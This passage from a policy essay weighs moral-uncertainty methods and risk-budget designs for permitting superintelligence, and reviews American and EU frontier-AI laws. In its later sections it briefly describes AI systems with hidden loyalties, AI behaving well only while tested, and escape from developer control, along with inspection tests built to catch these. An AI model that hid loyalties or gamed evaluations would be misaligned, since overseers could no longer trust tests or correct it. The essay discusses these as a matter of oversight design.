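Bostrom (2009) proposed a different method, which he was developing with Toby Ord. Each moral view gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to its probability of being correct. The delegates negotiate and vote, and we do what they decide. Bostrom called this a kind of metaphor and admitted that it left some details open. Newberry and Ord (2021) later worked out a more specific version in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

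In such a parliament, people with 5% of the seats have 5% of the votes however bad they think an outcome would be, so they can't dominate by assigning it a very large number. But if supporters of the person-affecting view held 60% of the seats, they could permit the example project by simple majority and ignore everyone else. To prevent a majority from dominating in this way, Newberry and Ord prefer a rule under which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote.

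This rule gives even a majority a reason to compromise. Suppose developers could change the project in two ways. The first would reduce the risk of astronomical suffering from 0.05% to 0.01% but raise the risk of extinction from 0.5% to 0.8%. The second would have the same effects but also give humans more control, cutting the risk of disempowerment from 1% to 0.4%.

| Design | Total view | Person-affecting view | Suffering-focused view | Average with shares of 30%, 60% and 10% |
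|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.6% | 1.2% | 5.5% | 2.05% |
| Lower suffering | 2.46% | 1.3% | 1.53% | 1.67% |
| Lower suffering, more human control | 1.92% | 1.18% | 1.47% | 1.43% |

If the parliament votes on the original design, only the person-affecting delegates support it, so it has a 60% chance of winning. The lower-suffering design is slightly worse by their standards, but the suffering-focused delegates also support it, which raises the chance to 70%. Suppose the delegates measure their gain by how far a design falls below the 2% threshold. The original gives the person-affecting delegates a 60% chance of gaining 0.8 points, for an expected gain of 0.48. The lower-suffering design gives them a 70% chance of gaining 0.7, for an expected gain of 0.49, so the deal is just worthwhile. The person-affecting delegates would do much better with the design that also keeps more human control,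 because everyone would vote for it.

No government would decide by lottery whether to allow superintelligence, but the exercise can help negotiators find designs that more people could support.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine a more mathematical kind of bargaining. In a standard solution from economics, the parties choose the option with the highest product of their gains over what they would get if talks failed. Multiplying all of one view's numbers by a thousand makes every option's product a thousand times larger, so the choice doesn't change and the parties don't need a shared unit. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism than averaging, but tentatively conclude that averaging is better overall.

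Bargaining also depends heavily on what happens if talks fail. Supporters of the ban have little reason to make concessions if it would continue, but they have to accept almost any deal that makes the project safer if companies would build superintelligence anyway. The result can therefore reflect who loses less by waiting, which has nothing to do with whose moral view is more plausible.

### Requiring every major view to accept

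The strictest method permits a project only if its weighted total is below the threshold on every major moral view. In the example, only the design with lower suffering and more human control passes. The lower-suffering design fails because its weighted total is 2.46% on the total view, although its average and its parliament result look good.

This method respects people who disagree for good reasons. *Moral uncertainty and public justification* says that intelligent people who reason "in good faith" will predictably reach different conclusions about morality. A decision that could kill everyone seems particularly bad to impose on people whose reasonable objections have gone unanswered. The method also doesn't require shares of influence, so nobody has to decide how likely the total view is to be correct.

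If a project must meet the threshold under every view, the strictest view can block it alone, even with only a 1% share. In an average, a view with that share would have little effect unless its numbers were huge. Negotiators would have a reason to exaggerate their weights. A government that wanted to block a rival's project could claim to find astronomical suffering 10,000 times as bad as extinction. Applying the same 2% threshold to every view also requires a shared unit, though supporters of each view could instead set a threshold on their own scale.

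Someone would also have to decide which views are major. Choosing them by popularity could exclude views that philosophers take seriously. Participants in experiments by Caviola and colleagues thought it was good to create happy people, contrary to the strict person-affecting view. In a study they cite, only 15% of people thought that a future child's suffering, but not its happiness, was relevant to whether a couple should have the child.

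The method favors the ban if only the launch needs everyone's acceptance. Someone with a person-affecting view might consider the ban unacceptable, because people who could have been cured would die while it lasted. If both choices needed everyone's acceptance, there might be no permissible choice. Supporters of this method therefore need a reason to treat the ban as the default. The best one is probably that governments can lift a ban later but can't undo extinction, although this won't persuade people who expect to die before the ban ends.

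### Absolute priority for one outcome

Some people think one outcome is so bad that no reduction in any other risk could justify making it more likely. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Vinding's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) discusses lexical priority for extreme suffering, in theory and in practice.

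A weighted total can't express this idea with any finite weight. If astronomical suffering had infinite weight, any chance of it would make the total infinite. Every project would exceed the risk budget, and so would the baseline, which carries some of the same risk. Calculating the risk a project adds would then mean subtracting infinity from infinity, which is undefined.

Assessors could instead compare projects by the probability of the worst outcome and consider the other outcomes only to break ties. Suppose one project has a 0.05% chance of astronomical suffering and a 0.5% chance of extinction, while another has a 0.0499% chance of astronomical suffering and a 50% chance of extinction. Assessors who gave suffering absolute priority would choose the second project, accepting nearly four billion more expected deaths to reduce the chance of astronomical suffering by one in a million. Exact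 ties almost never happen, so the other four outcomes would have practically no influence.

Giving extinction absolute priority has the same kind of problem, because it would justify a permanent world dictatorship to reduce the risk of extinction from 0.5% to 0.4999%. Very large finite weights have nearly the same problem. If astronomical suffering counted as a million times as bad as extinction, a one-in-a-million reduction in its probability would still be worth as much as preventing certain extinction.

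Nobody can estimate these probabilities to one part in a million, so the ranking would depend on errors in the estimates. Supporters of absolute priority could respond by ignoring differences too small to measure, such as anything below 0.001 percentage points. But a developer could then relax a safeguard ten times, adding 0.0009 points each time, and raise the risk by 0.009 points without making a change that counted. Assessors can prevent this by measuring every change from the same starting point, which amounts to setting a fixed limit on the probability of that outcome.

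## One combined limit or a separate limit for each outcome

A separate limit on each outcome prevents trades that a limit on the total allows. Suppose several organizations share control of a superintelligence project and sometimes disagree about safety. The project has a 0.7% risk of causing extinction and a 0.4% risk of causing a permanent dictatorship. If a single careful owner took over, the risk of extinction would fall to 0.1%, but the risk of dictatorship would rise to 0.9%. The total would fall from 1.1% to 1.0%, so any limit on the total that allowed the original project would also allow the change. A limit of 0.8% on each outcome would allow the original project but forbid the change.

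But the limit on dictatorship might rule out the safer plan. If dictatorship is half as bad as extinction, the weighted total is 0.55% with a single owner and 0.9% with shared control. Shared control has the lower total only if dictatorship is more than 1.2 times as bad as extinction.

Scher and colleagues face a similar trade-off in their draft treaty. They admit that a worldwide halt "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", although they expect less of that risk under a halt than on the current path. They also think humanity could probably survive an extreme concentration of power, and that permanent disempowerment by AI is a greater and more irreversible danger. A drafter who agreed might set a fairly loose limit on the risk of dictatorship. But humanity could survive a dictatorship without ever escaping it, and a dictatorship that AI had made permanent would be just as irreversible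 as disempowerment by AI.

### Four designs

Two more invented plans help show how the designs differ. In the open release, anyone can use the system, so no group dominates, but somebody is more likely to cause a disaster. The rushed launch has fairly high risks of both outcomes. The weighted total again counts dictatorship as half as bad as extinction.

| Plan | Extinction | Dictatorship | Unweighted total, limit 1.2% | Weighted total, limit 1% | Separate limits of 0.8% | Separate limits and a 1.2% cap |
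|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control | 0.7% | 0.4% | Pass (1.1%) | Pass (0.9%) | Pass | Pass |
| Single owner | 0.1% | 0.9% | Pass (1.0%) | Pass (0.55%) | Fail | Fail |
| Open release | 1.0% | 0.1% | Pass (1.1%) | Fail (1.05%) | Fail | Fail |
| Rushed launch | 0.7% | 0.7% | Fail (1.4%) | Fail (1.05%) | Pass | Fail |

An unweighted total permits any mix of risks that stays under the limit. It suits governments that can't agree on weights, and people who think all the counted outcomes are about equally bad. But it lets a developer replace the risk of a mild outcome with the risk of a terrible one. A change that cut the risk of comfortable AI rule by 0.3 percentage points and raised the risk of astronomical suffering by 0.2 points would lower the total, though almost everyone would think it made the project worse.

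A weighted total prevents that exchange and permits the plans with the least expected harm, so it should appeal to anyone who judges a gamble by its average result. But developers would try to influence the weights. The rushed launch fails with a weighted total of 1.05%, but it would pass with 0.98% if its developer persuaded the drafters to lower the weight of dictatorship from 0.5 to 0.4. A developer could also offset an increase in a risk that assessors can measure by claiming a reduction in one that they can't. Suppose a relaxed safeguard adds 0.3 points of extinction risk, and the developer claims, though nobody can check, that a new company policy cuts the risk of astronomical suffering by 0.01 points. If suffering has a weight of 100, the claimed cut lowers the weighted total by a full point.

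Separate limits suit people who think a lower risk of death can't justify a higher risk of tyranny. They also help negotiators, because a country that especially fears dictatorship can insist on a strict limit for it without agreeing on weights. The drawback is that a developer can use up every limit at once. With five outcomes and a limit of 0.8% on each, a project could pass with a total risk of 4%. In the table, separate limits permit the rushed launch and forbid the single owner, even though the single owner's weighted total is only about half as large.

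Developers could also reclassify a risk under an outcome whose limit still has room. If a project had nearly reached its limit for dictatorship, its developer might argue that the dictator would depend so heavily on AI advisers that the outcome should count as rule by AI.

Adding an overall cap prevents developers from using up every separate limit, and makes relabeling less useful because the total stays the same. Cautious governments would probably favor this design. It is also the hardest to pass, and only shared control passes it in the table. The cap has no effect unless it is lower than the sum of the separate limits, so negotiators who wanted a cap in name only could set it at 1.6%. If it were as low as 0.8%, the separate limits would be redundant.

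Separate limits with a cap seem the best of the four, as long as the separate limits are loose enough to stop only extreme trades. If the limit on dictatorship were 1% instead of 0.8%, the single owner would pass, but a developer still couldn't use the whole 1.2% on dictatorship.

None of these designs limits total risk if each project gets its own budget. Ten projects with an independent 1% risk each would have a combined risk of 9.6%, so a company could get around the limit by dividing its work among subsidiaries. A single budget should cover every project in the world.

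The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress to regulate the most capable AI systems (frontier models), would allow more offsetting than any of the four designs. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the July version treats precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore offset extra risk by predicting larger benefits. Anyone who accepted the 1,400-year lives in Bostrom's simplest model could use this test to defend a 90% risk of extinction.

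### Stricter limits for worse outcomes

Separate limits can differ in strictness. In the American guidance for certifying large aircraft, each step up in severity makes the limit 100 times stricter. A minor failure may happen about once in 1,000 flight-hours, a major one once in 100,000, a hazardous one (which might kill a few people) once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one once in a billion.

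A risk budget could have tiers, for example 2% for comfortable AI rule, 1% for dictatorship, 0.5% for extinction and 0.05% for astronomical suffering. If the expected harm is the same at each limit, these numbers imply that dictatorship is half as bad as extinction and that astronomical suffering is ten times as bad as extinction. Drafters who choose tiers still have to judge how bad the outcomes are, but a rough ranking may be enough. The four limits add up to 3.55%, so this budget would probably also need a cap on the total.

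The aviation limits apply to each possible failure separately, not to all failures of the same severity combined. Regulators arrived at 1 in a billion by assuming that a plane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and aiming for a combined risk of 1 in 10 million. A treaty that copied this method would let developers raise the limit on an outcome by dividing it into several, so each limit should cover every route to its outcome. For example, if dictatorship through a military coup and dictatorship through a company's monopoly each had a 1% limit, the combined limit on dictatorship would be 2%.

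### The harms that existing laws list

Drafters looking for a ready-made list of outcomes will find that American lawmakers have largely settled on one. In AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an archived copy of California's law, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law covers three kinds of incident:

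- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a higher threshold of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's threshold and covers the same three kinds of incident. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

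Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). A federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, largely follows the states' definition of catastrophic risk (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The FRONTIER Act's list is nearly identical. Anthropic's draft bill also has the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and it covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control (The Brussels Times, *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law*, 2026).

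The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is broader. Companies that sign it agree to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The code sets no minimum number of deaths, and companies define their own risk tiers, mostly by what a model can do.

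| Outcome | California, New York and the FRONTIER Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Covered if it results from a single incident of a listed kind | Covered through weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Permanent disempowerment | Covered only if the AI escapes control and causes enough deaths, injuries or damage | Sudden loss of control covered; gradual loss of influence not named |
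| Extreme power concentration | Omitted | Not among the four risks, but could count as a risk to rights or society |
| Value lock-in | Omitted | Not among the four risks, but could count as a risk to society |
| Astronomical suffering | Omitted | Not among the four risks |

The American laws put extinction in the same class as an accident that injures 51 people. Because they require a single incident, they leave out gradual disempowerment, which might never involve an incident, and a series of smaller disasters that each kill 40 people.

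The American texts also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, so their definition would not cover a president who used AI to gain permanent power by legal means.

These omissions are reasonable for the laws' purpose, which is to make companies plan for and report accidents with current models. An official can count injuries soon after an accident but can't tell whether a society has locked in its values. The lists become a problem only if someone copies them into a condition for building superintelligence, because the risk budget would then include damage to a port but not a permanent world dictatorship.

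### Required conditions in place of probabilities

Nobody can reliably tell a 0.01% risk of astronomical suffering from a 0.05% risk, and the risk of value lock-in isn't much easier to estimate. For these two outcomes, drafters can require conditions that make them less likely instead of setting a limit on their probability. A project would have to meet every condition and stay within the numerical limits for the other outcomes.

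American legislators are already considering conditions of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills and describes the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, as the strongest. The act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think the center could in effect use this power to ban fully automated AI research. An inspector could check both requirements without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

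One condition for preventing lock-in could be dispersed control. No single person or organization should be able to change the system's goals, copy it or order it to use force. Several bodies with different interests would have to agree to any of these actions, since five committees that all answered to the same president would add little protection.

A second condition could be that people can reverse the deployment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists three things that people may keep when they delegate decisions to AI: effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. If an AI ran a country's power grid, for example, officials would need the authority to overrule it and another way to run the grid, and the legislature would need the power to change the AI's role.

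Developers should also have to let outsiders check the system for hidden loyalties. Inspectors could examine the training data and test whether the system favors particular people when nothing indicates that it is being watched. The inspectors need to be tested too, so one team could secretly train a loyalty into some copies of the system and ask the inspectors to identify those copies. If they missed the planted loyalty, their favorable report on the real system would be weak evidence that it has no hidden loyalties.

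The checks for astronomical suffering, such as testing whether the system carries out threats in simulated disputes, could become conditions in the same way.

Meeting a condition doesn't reduce a risk to zero. If the budget has an overall cap of 1.2% but sets conditions instead of numbers for lock-in and suffering, assessors might let the other outcomes use the whole cap. Drafters could prevent this by reserving part of the cap, say 0.3 percentage points, for the outcomes that have conditions. The size of the reserve would be arbitrary, but omitting it would treat these risks as zero.

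Critics can object that conditions are easier to satisfy on paper than in practice. A company could appoint an independent board but choose members who always agree with its chief executive, or install an off switch that nobody would dare to use because every hospital depended on the system. California's law shows how weak a written requirement can be. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that "describes how" they approach matters such as defining risk thresholds and using outside assessors, but they choose the thresholds themselves. Rep. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, wants a law under which safety "never depends on a company's promise" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

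The best reply is that a limit on probability is even easier to satisfy on paper. An assessor who wants a project to pass can write 0.01% instead of 0.05%, and nobody can prove the number wrong. But inspectors can test a condition by trying to break it. They could send the system an order to use force with only one of the required approvals, or make a city run without the system for a month. If the system obeys the order or the city can't cope, everyone can see that the project has failed.

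This reply is convincing for the boards and off switches, which people run. It is weaker for the system itself, because a superintelligence might recognize a test and behave well until it no longer had to. Repeating the tests after launch would help only while people could still withdraw the system. Developers should therefore have to meet the conditions at each stage of a gradual launch, starting while the system is still weak enough to control.

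### A drafting procedure

Drafters should start by settling the list of outcomes, before anyone has estimated the risks of a particular project. A government that knows its own project has a high risk of dictatorship has a strong reason to argue that dictatorship shouldn't count. Settling the list also means defining every term in it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes a proposed AI framework whose rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on "severe risk", which the framework never defines. It adds that a reportable "critical" incident still has no settled definition four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks. Drafters should suspect that they started too late if governments propose changes to the list soon after seeing an estimate, especially if each change would help the proposer's own project.

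Next, the drafters should write test cases, which are short descriptions of possible futures. Some should be hard, such as a disaster that makes everyone infertile or a world constitution that voters can amend only once a century. Others should describe bad futures that arise under a ban, because the same list has to work for the baseline. The cases are probably too easy if the drafters agree about all of them at the first reading, and the descriptions are too short if the drafters keep asking for more facts.

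Drafters then put each case in exactly one class, the worst one that fits. The infertility case shows why they should record their reasons. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes the loss of the ability to have children from extinction itself, because one leads to the other only under certain assumptions about biology and technology. A drafter who counts the case as extinction should write down the assumption that nobody will find a cure, so that later assessors can move the case if someone does. The classification has gone wrong if the same future adds to two totals, or if a case changes class when a project is close to one of its limits and no facts have changed.

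The drafters must also name who will judge whether a project passes. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations asked the US Senate in a September letter to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards, and to make audits mandatory and independent. The FRONTIER Act would require each of the largest developers to hire a licensed outside organization to assess it, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether these organizations were independent of the industry. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. Government evaluators have less reason to please a developer, but they may be poor judges of extreme power concentration, because their own government might gain the power. For that outcome, a treaty should include judges from rival countries.

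The judges also need to know who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft bill lists almost the same harms as the state laws, but safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could challenge an emergency order, and the government would then have to justify it. A conditional ban should instead forbid a project until its developer shows that it meets the budget. It is a bad sign if the judges never disagree with the developer, or if the developer replaces its assessor after an unfavorable report.

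The treaty should state when governments may change the list. Every year from 2027, a California agency must recommend updates to the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but this review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's oversight office may recommend changes to any part of the state's law in yearly reports that begin in 2028. A treaty could schedule a review of the whole list every five years and apply any changes only to projects that seek permission afterwards. Removing an outcome should require new evidence, such as proof that no computer program can suffer. Governments should be able to add an outcome between reviews if researchers discover a new danger, but a developer whose project is already under review should get time to respond.

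If the list of bad outcomes changes just before important decisions, someone is probably changing it to help a project. The reviews may have become a formality if the list stays the same for decades while researchers find new routes to disaster.
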